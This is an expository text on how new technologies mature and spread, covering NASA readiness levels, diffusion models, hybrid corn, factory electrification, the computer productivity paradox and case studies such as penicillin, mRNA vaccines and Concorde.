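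The customer or regulator also has to decide which tests count, and the answer can differ by component. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017), a history of how space agencies and governments assess new technology, reports that NASA planners in 1989 would accept electronic circuits for a mission after tests in simulated space conditions on the ground, but preferred to see propulsion systems work in space first. That preference meant sending equipment into space to test whether it was ready for a mission, which gave NASA an argument for building a space station.

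### NASA's technology readiness levels

The scheme in that 1989 paper, NASA's *technology readiness levels* (TRLs), grew into the most widely used scale for measuring how far a technology has progressed from an idea to a dependable system. It originally had seven levels. The engineer John Mankins added two more, and the nine-level version has been in use since 1991.

| Level | What the developers have achieved |
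|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic scientific principles |
| 2 | Worked out a possible application |
| 3 | Shown by experiment or analysis that the key function can work |
| 4 | Made a component or rough assembly work in the laboratory |
| 5 | Made it work in realistic conditions |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype system or subsystem in realistic conditions |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype system in space |
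| 8 | Finished the real system and qualified it for flight |
| 9 | Flown it successfully on real missions |

A "working prototype" could be anywhere from level 4 to level 7, depending on the conditions its makers tested it in. Most of the money is still unspent at that point. Héder cites a Boeing chief scientist who reviewed the company's projects in 2008 and found that most reached level 6 before using 10% of their total funds.

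The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, began using the scale in 1999. It had found that weapons programmes ran late and over budget mainly when they adopted immature technology, and it recommended that the military accept only technology at level 7 or above.

In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) tested the idea on 28 NASA programmes. They measured slippage as the extra time a programme took divided by its original estimate, so a programme planned for four years that took six slipped by 50%. They gave each programme one readiness level by averaging its components' levels, weighted by cost, and rounding down.

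| Readiness level at the start | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean slippage | 78% | 57% | 20% | 19% | 7% |

A smooth curve fits these averages very well, accounting for 94% of the variation among them (its R²). But there are only five averages, each covering about six programmes, and averaging hides most of the differences between programmes. At every level, even level 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. The curve that Dubos and colleagues fitted to the worst cases, however, implies a slippage of about 210% at level 4.

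Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, re-examined the same 28 programmes. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, report that his own regression had an R² of only 26%. When he repeated the calculations of Dubos and colleagues and adjusted for the small number of data points, the R² was 52% in one case and 2% in another. Low readiness probably does make long delays more likely, but it is a poor predictor of how late a particular programme will be.

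Kamp and Malalla (2019), in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, also found a significant relationship between estimated readiness and schedule changes in 48 large American weapons programmes. About 54% of the programmes met the Government Accountability Office's standard for mature technology, 41% for mature design, and only 7% for mature production. Software problems in particular tended to appear late, during tests under operational conditions. Kamp and Malalla left out cancelled programmes, so the figures for all programmes are presumably worse.

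Slippage measures how wrong the first estimate was, not how long the work took. For durations, El-Khoury and Kenley use other researchers' interviews at NASA about 19 aeronautical technologies. For the 12 with complete records, the time from technology readiness level 6 to level 9 ranged from 1.3 to 19 years, with a median of about five. These figures cover only technologies that reached level 9, and some of the dates come from people's memories.

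The spread of remaining times narrows sharply once a technology reaches level 6, which El-Khoury and Kenley see as support for the GAO's advice. However, much of the narrowing seems to come from one case, the tiltrotor (an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane), which spent 22 years between levels 5 and 6.

Technologies that moved quickly through one early level usually moved quickly through the next, up to level 5. After level 6, early speed had almost no relation to later speed. One possible reason is that research laboratories hand the work over at about that point to the people who have to build an operational system. The finding is tentative, because there were at most 12 cases for the later levels, but it is a reason for forecasters not to assume that rapid progress in the laboratory will lead to a rapid launch.

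### Where the scale stops

A readiness level records what developers have already done. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that one technology at level 6 may have long and expensive work ahead of it, while another at level 2 has an easy path. The levels also show only order, so there is no reason to expect the step from 6 to 7 to take as long as the step from 3 to 4.

For deployment lag, the more serious limitation is that the scale ends too early. NASA designed it for developing technology for its own missions, so a system that works in space in effect already has a customer. Héder criticises the European Union for treating the same nine levels as a path from idea to market. A product can reach level 9 and still be too expensive for any buyer, or lose to a competitor.

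He adds that conditions in space hardly change, but those in other settings do. SHA-1, a method for checking whether a digital file has been altered, was secure when it came out in 1995. By 2015, computing had become so cheap that an attacker could forge a match for about $100,000. SHA-1 had been through every level of the scale before it stopped being fit for use, but the scale has no level for technologies that are no longer fit for use.

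Several organisations have tried to extend the scale. The IEA's *Innovation Gaps* adds a tenth level for products that still need to be integrated at scale and an eleventh for those with predictable growth. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels* keeps the nine technical levels but adds a separate score based on 17 other risks, including demand, supply chains and regulation. The National Academies' *The Power of Change* (2016) redefines level 9 as wide-scale commercial deployment. "Level 9" can therefore mean that a technology has worked once in service or that it is already in wide commercial use.

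Many of the 640 energy technologies that the IEA tracks seem to stall at level 9, where NASA's scale ends. Of the nearly 400 designs and components that were not yet on the market in 2020, about 40% have since moved up at least one step, compared with only 20% of those that were already commercially available. About 115 technologies are now on sale but hardly used, and almost 80 of these reached level 9 more than five years ago. Some have probably lost to better alternatives and will never spread. Others, such as proven insulation materials for buildings, work well but are still held up by landlords, regulators or a lack of customers.

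## Why good products spread slowly and pay off late

A product can work well, sell at a fair price and still take decades to spread. This may be because most potential users don't know enough about it, or because they do but wouldn't yet profit from using it. Forecasters need to tell these apart, because publicity helps only when people lack information. If using the product isn't profitable, it has to become cheaper or better. Even after a product is in wide use, firms may have to rebuild their factories and change how they work before it raises output.

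### Two explanations of the S-curve

Epidemic models assume that people adopt a product after contact with someone who already has it. If *F* is the share of potential users who have adopted, and *q* measures how persuasive the contacts are, then

d*F*/d*t* = *q* · *F* · (1 − *F*)

Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to meet, and slow at the end because there are few people left to persuade. The solution is the *logistic curve*:

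*F*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*q*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t*₀ is the date when half have adopted the product. If *q* is 0.5 per year, adoption takes about nine years to go from 1% to 50% and another nine to reach 99%.

Griliches (1957) fitted this curve to American farm data in *Hybrid Corn*. The curve matched well, but he offered no theory of why farmers took so long. According to David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, the economist Edwin Mansfield supplied the word-of-mouth theory four years later.

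A logistic curve can't start from zero, since the first adopter has nobody to learn from. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added a term *p* for people who adopt without any such contact, for example because of advertising:

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *q* · *F*) · (1 − *F*)

Suppose 1,000 farms could use a new machine, with *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4, and we calculate adoption one year at a time. In the first year, 2% of the farms, or 20, adopt the machine. In the second year, each remaining farm has a 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 2.8% chance of adopting it, so about 27 of the 980 do.

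| Year | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New adopters | 20 | 37 | 64 | 95 | 110 | 91 | 52 | 22 |
| Total adopters | 20 | 85 | 198 | 372 | 588 | 784 | 908 | 966 |

If *p* is only 0.01, the total takes two years longer to pass 500, even though the machine is just as good and its owners are just as persuasive.

Threshold models produce the same shape even when every potential buyer knows about the product. The economic historian Paul David developed one to explain the spread of the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost about the same on every farm but saved more labour on farms with more grain, so it paid only above a certain acreage. David argues that smaller farms needed not only news of the machine but also a lower price relative to harvest wages and the better design that Cyrus McCormick patented in 1845.

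Suppose the typical farm has 50 acres of grain, and the share of farms with more than *z* acres is 1/(1 + (*z*/50)^4). At first the reaper pays only above 100 acres, so 6% of farms buy one. If this break-even size falls by 10% a year, it reaches 50 acres after about seven years, when half the farms have a reaper, and 25 acres after about fourteen, when 94% do. The share of farms with a reaper follows an exact logistic curve, with a slope of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 per year, even though every farmer knew all about reapers from the start.

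David also describes a third mechanism, in which no firm switches methods. If firms with a new, cheaper method earn higher profits and reinvest them, they grow faster than their rivals, and the new method's share of output again follows a logistic curve.

We therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve why adoption was slow, but who adopted and when is more useful evidence. If thresholds matter, the earliest adopters should be those with the most to gain, and adoption should stall when the price stops falling. If ignorance matters more, adoption should follow contacts and publicity, and should continue at a constant price.

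### Hybrid corn and profit

Hybrid corn is the classic test case. Its seed comes from crossing specially bred parent lines, and the crop yields more than ordinary corn. Griliches summarised adoption in each area with three numbers: when it began, how fast it spread and where it levelled off. In a shorter account, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he attributed the differences between areas in all three largely to profit.

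The starting date depended mostly on the seed producers. Breeders had the basic method by 1918, but a hybrid suited to Iowa might do badly in Alabama, so they had to develop new ones for each region. Companies began where they could sell the most seed. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. The rank correlation between an area's density of corn-growing and its starting date was 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast, where public research stations produced few important hybrids before the mid-1940s. A large part of the South's delay came from farmers having no good hybrid to buy for much of that time, rather than from slowness to accept one.

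Profit also helps explain how quickly farmers switched to hybrids. Hybrids yielded about 15–20% more almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels was larger on better land. A 15% gain is nine bushels on an acre that yields 60, but only three on an acre that yields 20. Farmers switched fastest in and around Iowa, where yields were high, and slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but they had levelled off at 30–60% in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were low and erratic.

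Rural sociologists objected that Griliches had neglected farmers' beliefs and social ties. He replied that these might determine which farmer in a district adopted first, but varied too little between regions to explain the regional differences in adoption. He conceded that poor land and poor people were hard to separate in the American data. His best evidence for separating the two is the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow although the farmers were not especially poor.

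David objects that the seed was only part of the cost. To get the full benefit, a farmer might also need fertiliser tanks, a new well, weed control and enough credit to survive a failed harvest. Two neighbours could therefore face the same seed price and yield but different profits, and some of the farmers who refused hybrids were right to do so.

The economic historian Richard Sutch challenges the profit explanation more directly in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, arguing that hybrids had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936. He attributes early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company. Droughts in 1934 and 1936 then led more farmers to switch, and later hybrids were better. If Sutch is right, profit drove adoption only after persuasion had started it.

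The regional pattern is still good evidence that profit mattered. But it doesn't explain why farmers on the best land in Iowa took years to switch. Almost none of them planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time, which suggests that they wanted to see results on their own fields. Griliches later wrote that he had not been "entirely happy" with a curve in which adoption depended only on time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had explored a model that tied the rate of adoption directly to profit.

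### When it pays to wait

Farmers buy seed every year, so a bad choice affects only one season. A machine may last for decades, so its buyer has to consider what will be on sale next year. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in a 1976 paper, later reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). Waiting to buy a machine looks irrational if technology stands still, but it can make sense if the buyer expects machines to improve.

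Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and saves its owner $25,000 a year, and money in the bank earns 5%. If the price is steady, a firm that waits a year gives up $25,000 in savings to earn $5,000 in interest, so it should buy now. But if the firm expects the price to fall to $70,000 in a year, waiting gains it $30,000 from the lower price and the same $5,000 in interest. After subtracting the $25,000 in lost savings, the firm comes out $10,000 ahead by waiting, even though the machine would pay for itself in four years at today's price.

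In general, a firm should wait as long as

annual benefit < interest on the price + expected fall in price over the year

Faster progress can therefore slow adoption for a while. In the example, if the firm expects the price to fall by only 10% in the following year, waiting would save $7,000 plus $3,500 in interest, so the firm should buy. Sales take off when progress slows, which a forecaster who watches only the technology would not expect.

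Where costs follow Wright's law, waiting for lower prices can also delay them, because costs fall as more units are produced. Buyers with unusually large benefits have to go first, so the threshold model complements Rosenberg's argument. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) tested a model of firms that expect improvements and found support for Rosenberg. Expected improvements should delay adoption less when buyers can rent or cancel, since they lose little by starting now and switching later.

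### Electric motors in old factories

The best-known case of a late payoff is the electrification of American factories. David used it in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* to argue that economists expected too much of computers too soon. Around 1900, two decades after Edison's light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work.

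A nineteenth-century factory usually had one big steam engine or water wheel, which turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, and fire could spread between floors through the belt holes.

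Electric motors entered factories in about 1883. At first, manufacturers used them only to replace the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

In the 1890s some firms began to use *group drive*, in which a smaller motor turned a short shaft for each group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. With group drive, a firm could shut down one department while the others ran, and it typically used 20–25% less coal. But fuel for power was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so this saving hardly affected the total.

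The large gains came with *unit drive*, which gave each machine its own motor. This was expensive, because the motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same group. Each had to handle its own machine's peak load, while a shared motor could be smaller because its machines didn't all peak at once. But manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, move them easily and run cranes overhead. With no shafts to hold up, buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker reported that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A superintendent at the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

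The share of factory drive from electric motors grew as follows. The figures for 1889 to 1904 come from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the 1909 figure from Devine, and the last two from David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

| Year | 1889 | 1899 | 1904 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
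| Electric share | under 0.5% | about 5% | 11% | 25% | just over 50% | nearly 80% |

Factory productivity lagged behind this curve. Economists usually measure it as *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. According to David and Wright, TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. If 20% of factory drive counts as widespread use, electric motors passed that point by 1909, so the payoff gap was at least ten years. The surge came nearly forty years after the first factory motor.

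In his 1990 article, David found that the growth of motors driving individual machines and tools could account statistically for about half of the acceleration, which leaves room for other causes. David and Wright stress that mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed. Relative to prices, hourly industrial wages rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to save labour. Henry Ford's assembly line also spread in the same decade. Unit drive made many of these changes easier, so it is hard to say how much of the acceleration would have happened without it.

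Manufacturers' ignorance of unit drive is a poor explanation for the delay. Engineers were publishing its advantages by 1901, and by 1904 most observers expected it to replace other methods for nearly all large tools. Although the early reports probably came from the firms that gained most and from people with motors to sell, manufacturers had plenty of chances to hear about unit drive 20 years before the surge.

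### Old equipment, liability and regulation

David and Wright think factories were slow to adopt electric power before the 1920s largely because existing plants were still too useful to replace. Suppose a new electric factory can make a product for $90 a unit, including $30 for the building and machines. Building and running an old-style factory costs $105 a unit, including $25 for the building and machines. A firm starting from nothing would build the electric factory. But a firm that owns an old-style factory has already paid the $25, so it keeps that factory and makes the product for another $80 a unit.

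If factories last 40 years and a fortieth of them wear out each year, a new design needs 20 years to reach half of them, even if every builder chooses it immediately. A growing industry changes faster because owners can build new plants without waiting for old ones to close, so the strong investment of the 1920s helped. Some owners still kept the old design for a very long time. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

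Liability can delay adoption even when the average user would gain. A manager who approves a new system may get little credit for the savings but most of the blame for an accident. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and a new product has none. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that banks are holding back from AI agents partly because they might have to pay if an agent bought something a customer didn't want. Rob Hornby, joint head of the consultancy AlixPartners, told her that firms that fear being liable are stopping the activity. This is one consultant's impression and doesn't show how much activity has stopped.

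The effect can also go the other way. Electric drive removed the belt holes through which fires spread, so many factories got lower insurance premiums.

Regulation has a similarly mixed record. European limits on burning gas for electricity held back the gas turbine for 15 years. In American electrification, the level of government mattered more than the amount of regulation. David and Wright describe how power companies moved largely from town to state regulation, which let them build large power stations and connect them across whole regions. The real price of their electricity fell substantially from about 1914–17, when factory electrification also gained momentum.

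### Solow's remark about computers

In a July 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business outside farming had grown by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, but growth slowed to 1.3% a year from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996.

David sorts economists' explanations of this "productivity paradox" into three groups. Some thought the statistics missed real improvements, such as being able to book flights at any hour. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, or that firms owned too few of them to affect overall productivity. Daniel Sichel estimated that hardware and software together added only about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth between 1987 and 1993. David preferred the third, that computers are a general-purpose technology like electricity and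 that the economy was still in a long transition.

David's figures suggest that computers were not yet "everywhere" in the sense that matters for output. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from all their durable equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. He compares computer use in the late 1980s with factory electrification at the start of the twentieth century.

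Firms also used computers much as they had first used motors. They used many personal computers mostly as simple terminals for the company mainframe, and so used only a fraction of their power. The computers let people produce more reports and better-looking ones, but by David's account they did little to change how groups of people worked together.

American productivity growth did recover. It roughly doubled in the mid-1990s and stayed high until about 2004. David had predicted a recovery, which counts in his favour, and the electric motor was a good guide to the delay. But it was a poor guide to how long the benefits would last. Productivity growth slowed again after about 2004 while computers continued to spread, whereas the 1920s surge began a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

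### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned the transition argument into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain people, redesign jobs and write new procedures. These are investments, because they cost money now and pay off later, but national accounts mostly don't count them. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level while firms invest, and rises above it when they collect the returns. A graph of the error over time is shaped like a J.

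Suppose a firm pays 100 people throughout, and each of them makes one unit a year. For three years, 10 of them stop making goods and redesign how the firm works. They then return to production, and output rises to 105 units a year.

| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Productivity with the redesign counted as an asset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

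During the redesign, the firm produces 100 units of value, 90 in goods and 10 in a better organisation, but the statistics count only the goods. By the end, it has an asset that cost 30 units to build and doesn't appear in the statistics. If assets normally earn 10% a year, three of the five extra units are an ordinary return on that asset, and only about two are a gain in productivity. The statistics therefore overstate both the loss during the redesign and the gain afterwards.

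Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used stock-market values to estimate the hidden assets of real firms. If the premium investors pay for firms with a lot of software far exceeds what the software cost, the difference may be the value of the reorganisation that went with it. After correcting for hidden assets linked to computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of American TFP was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. This estimate depends on the stock market being right. A high share price can also reflect monopoly profits or excessive optimism, which the method would count as useful hidden capital.

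A more basic objection is that people can use a J-curve to explain away any disappointing productivity figure. They can attribute low productivity to investment by firms, and if it is still low ten years later, to even more investment. The objection matters now because people are using the same precedents to explain AI's missing effect on national productivity. Peck, for example, cites both factory electrification and Solow's remark.

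The J-curve may explain why computers didn't end the growth slowdown sooner, but it can't explain most of the slowdown. A constant amount of hidden investment lowers the *level* of measured output but not its growth. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, hidden investment has to rise by about 1% of output every year, so after ten years it would equal a tenth of the economy. From 1972 to 1988, growth was about 1.75 points below its earlier rate, and hiding that much would have required hidden investment of more than a quarter of measured output by the end. That isn't credible for computers, which were barely present in 1979.

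Hidden investment should also leave traces, such as training hours, consultants' fees and staff moved from production to redesign. If productivity is weak and firms are spending little on such things, they are not in the early part of a J-curve.

The clearest evidence against the model would come from comparing firms. If the model is right, firms that spent heavily on reorganising should fall behind similar firms at first and later overtake them. If they finish reorganising and are still no more productive several years later, the model has failed for that technology. If they do overtake the others, the evidence is less conclusive, since well-managed firms may be both more willing to reorganise and more productive anyway. The forecaster has to say beforehand how many years to allow, because otherwise any failure can be treated as a reason to wait longer.

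## Prototypes that spread within years and prototypes that never did

Average lags are several decades, but some technologies spread within a few years and many prototypes never spread at all. Four fast cases and four slow ones suggest what can shorten the lag. All eight are famous partly because they are extreme, so they are better for ruling out simple explanations than for proving one.

### X-rays

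On 8 November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen noticed that a covered discharge tube in his Würzburg laboratory made a nearby fluorescent card glow. Around the turn of the year he sent other physicists a picture of the bones in his wife's hand. By March 1896 John Macintyre, a doctor and electrical engineer, had permission to open an X-ray laboratory at Glasgow Royal Infirmary. It was the first such unit to serve patients, according to the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow's *Glasgow and X-rays*.

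Doctors could start this quickly because the equipment already existed. An X-ray machine needed a high-voltage coil and a Crookes tube (a glass tube with almost all the air pumped out), and many physics laboratories owned both. One tube design from the early 1880s proved "splendidly adapted" to the work, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Notes on Early Experiments with X-Rays in the Laboratory at Dartmouth*. Two men in Philadelphia had even made an X-ray picture in 1890 without realising what it was. In *Roentgen's Discovery*, in the spring of 1896, the physician Henry Cattell put the cost of a full outfit at no more than $50 and expected most doctors to own one soon.

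The main engineering problem was the tube. Early pictures could take an hour or more. Mould (2011), in *Promienie X w latach 1896-1897*, names two major improvements from early 1896: a metal target for the cathode rays to hit, in place of the glass wall, and a curved cathode that focused the rays on a small spot. Tubes were still unreliable because the vacuum inside them changed with use. If it became too high, the tube could puncture, and if it became too low, the X-rays were too weak to give a good picture.

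Buying a machine was not the same as using it. The Pennsylvania Hospital in Philadelphia bought one in 1897, and by 1900 medical writers widely described X-rays as the best way to diagnose a fracture. Howell (2016), in *Early Clinical Use of the X-Ray*, sampled 400 of the hospital's case records from each of four years to see how many patients had actually had an X-ray:

| Year | 1900 | 1909 | 1920 | 1925 |
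|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1.3% | 7% | 17% | 25% |
| Patients with fractures | 8.7% | 50% | 100% | 86% |

The fracture samples are small. The error ranges imply that the 8.7% was two patients out of 23, so the true share in 1900 could have been anywhere from 1% to 28%. But Howell found a similar pattern at the New York Hospital, and the timing of the X-rays also suggests that doctors didn't rely on them at first. In the early years patients waited an average of 10 to 12 days after admission for one, when a doctor would already have decided how to treat the bone. By 1925 the median wait was well under a day.

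Howell attributes the change mainly to how the hospital was organised. In 1912 it put David Bowen in charge of the machine. He made X-rays his career, ran his own department and kept a share of the fees from paying patients. New standard forms also made it obvious when a test was missing. These changes were complementary investments, like the rebuilt factories that electric motors needed.

The machines were also improving. The Coolidge tube of 1913 greatly reduced exposure times, and by 1920 some pictures needed only a hundredth of a second, according to *Some New Uses for X-Rays* (1920). Since this tube arrived between Howell's second and third samples, we can't tell from his figures how much was due to better organisation and how much to better equipment. Either way, X-rays took about four months to go from discovery to a hospital and about 25 years to become routine for broken bones, even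 in a hospital that had bought a machine early.

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming noticed in September 1928 that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. He published the finding in 1929, but the mould's active substance, penicillin, was unstable and hard to extract. He used it mainly to keep unwanted bacteria out of laboratory cultures. A Sheffield doctor, Cecil Paine, cured a few eye infections with crude mould extract in 1930 but didn't publish his results. For most of the decade, hardly anyone tried to turn penicillin into a medicine.

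A team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up penicillin again in the late 1930s. On 25 May 1940 they infected eight mice with a lethal dose of bacteria and gave penicillin to four. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive. In February 1941 the team treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, who was dying of an infection. He improved for several days, and the team recovered some of the penicillin from his urine to use again, but the supply ran out and he died.

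Penicillin clearly worked, so the problem was making enough of it. The mould grew as a mat on the surface of a shallow liquid, so the Oxford team had to grow it in hundreds of small vessels. Factories solved this with *deep-tank fermentation*, stirring a large tank and blowing sterile air through it so that the mould grew throughout the liquid. Researchers at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield by feeding the mould a waste product of cornstarch production. In 1943 they found a strain on a cantaloupe that grew well in deep tanks, and other laboratories used X-rays and ultraviolet light to produce mutants that yielded still more.

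Pfizer opened a penicillin plant in Brooklyn in March 1944 with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks. American penicillin production rose about 79-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944. Mass production came four years after the mouse experiment and about 16 years after Fleming's plate.

The American and British governments had also paid chemists to find a way of making penicillin without the mould. Dozens of laboratories worked on this but produced no useful amount during the war. The first full synthesis came in 1957. If the governments had relied only on chemical synthesis, which looked like the more modern method, penicillin would not have been available for use in the war.

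### The fission bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938, five years after Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. The United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped another on Hiroshima three weeks later.

The hardest step was producing the explosive material. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which can't sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs, and the rare uranium-235 is difficult to separate because the two are chemically almost identical. The Manhattan Project built plants for three separation methods at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium, an alternative to uranium-235. *Invention*, a chapter of David Edgerton's book *The Shock of the Old*, reports that most of the project's $2 billion was spent on these two sites and only $70 million on research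 and development.

Parallel work also saved the plutonium bomb. The original plan was to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944, tests on reactor-made plutonium showed that this was too slow, because the metal would start to react before the pieces came together. Los Alamos already had a small group working on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and the laboratory switched most of its effort to that method.

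Edgerton argues that the Manhattan Project was less novel than its reputation suggests. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, had previously supervised the building of munitions plants under contracts worth far more. So when the physicists needed enormous factories, there was already an organisation that knew how to build them quickly.

### mRNA vaccines against COVID-19

Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. The American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health gave a volunteer the first dose of a vaccine on 16 March. In November, Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech reported that their vaccine had worked in a trial of about 44,000 people, and Britain began vaccinating the public with it on 8 December.

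An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making one protein of a virus. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. In 1990 researchers showed that injecting mRNA into mice could make their muscles produce a protein, but the body often destroyed the mRNA or reacted to it with inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of the mRNA's chemical building blocks greatly reduced the inflammation. Other groups developed tiny fat droplets to carry such molecules into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved a related kind of drug that used them. Work on an earlier coronavirus had also shown how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. By January 2020 companies had run human trials of mRNA vaccines for other diseases, but none was on the market.

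Companies developed vaccines quickly in 2020 mainly because they overlapped work they normally do in sequence. They began large trials before they had finished analysing the small ones, and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This would usually be financially reckless, but governments had agreed to pay for much of it.

Moderna's next vaccine gives a rough idea of how much the emergency sped up the COVID-19 vaccine. It uses the same technology against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections, and took more than three years to go from its first human trial to American approval in May 2024. The COVID-19 vaccine took nine months. Some of the difference arose because trials finish sooner when infections are more common.

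| Technology | Earlier step | Prototype does its task | Use begins on a large scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Accidental picture, 1890 | November 1895 | Hospitals from 1896, routine use later |
| Penicillin | Fleming's plate, 1928 | Mice survive, May 1940 | Mass production, 1944 |
| Fission bomb | Nucleus split, 1938 | Test explosion, July 1945 | August 1945 |
| mRNA vaccine | Protein made in mice, 1990 | Large trial succeeds, November 2020 | Public vaccination, December 2020 |

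For the bomb and the mRNA vaccines, almost all the time passed before the prototype had been shown to work. The lag afterwards was only weeks because the factories were ready. It would be unfair to compare those weeks with Gross and colleagues' median of 18 years from laboratory to first sale, since builders of cars and televisions didn't set up mass production before they had a working model.

### Four prototypes that stalled

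**Concorde** worked very well as a machine. It first flew on 2 March 1969, and from 1976 to 2003 it carried about 100 passengers at a time at twice the speed of sound. But only 14 ever flew for airlines, all with British Airways or Air France, although other airlines had taken options on dozens. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a large conventional jet, and its sonic boom led the United States to ban civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. Pan Am and TWA had given up their options that January, before the oil crisis made fuel far more expensive.

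The Boeing 747 first flew three weeks before Concorde. It was no faster than existing jets, but it carried three or four times as many people as Concorde and cut the cost per seat. An observer in 1969 who judged the two by technical achievement alone would probably have expected Concorde to be more successful, but Boeing went on to build more than 1,500 of the 747.

**NS Savannah** was the first nuclear-powered merchant ship. The US government launched it in 1959 to show a peaceful use of atomic energy and took it out of service in the early 1970s. The reactor worked, but oil was cheap, the ship needed a specially trained crew, and ports had to agree to let it in. Its designers also gave much of the space to passengers, which left less room for cargo. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union each built one nuclear merchant ship, but none led to wider adoption.

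The same technology spread quickly in navies. USS Nautilus went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955, and within about a decade the United States had dozens of nuclear submarines. A nuclear submarine could stay under for months, while a conventional one had to come up regularly because its diesel engine needed air to recharge the batteries. Cargo ships stay on the surface, so their owners didn't need a reactor to solve this problem.

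**High-temperature superconductors** carry electricity without resistance at very low temperatures that are still much easier to reach than those earlier superconductors needed. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered the first one at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1986. Early the next year, other researchers found one that works above 77 kelvin (−196°C), so cheap liquid nitrogen can cool it. Newspapers soon predicted floating trains and power lines without losses.

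The materials turned out to be brittle ceramics, and current flows poorly between their crystal grains unless the grains line up. Manufacturers eventually learned to grow thin, well-aligned layers on metal tape, but the tape is slow and expensive to make. Forty years after the discovery, it is still used mostly in short stretches of power cable, research magnets and experimental fusion reactors. Hospital MRI scanners, the largest market for superconducting magnets, mostly use an older metal alloy that must be kept colder but is easy to draw into wire. Fusion companies are the most likely source of large orders, which could lower the price, as Wright's law suggests.

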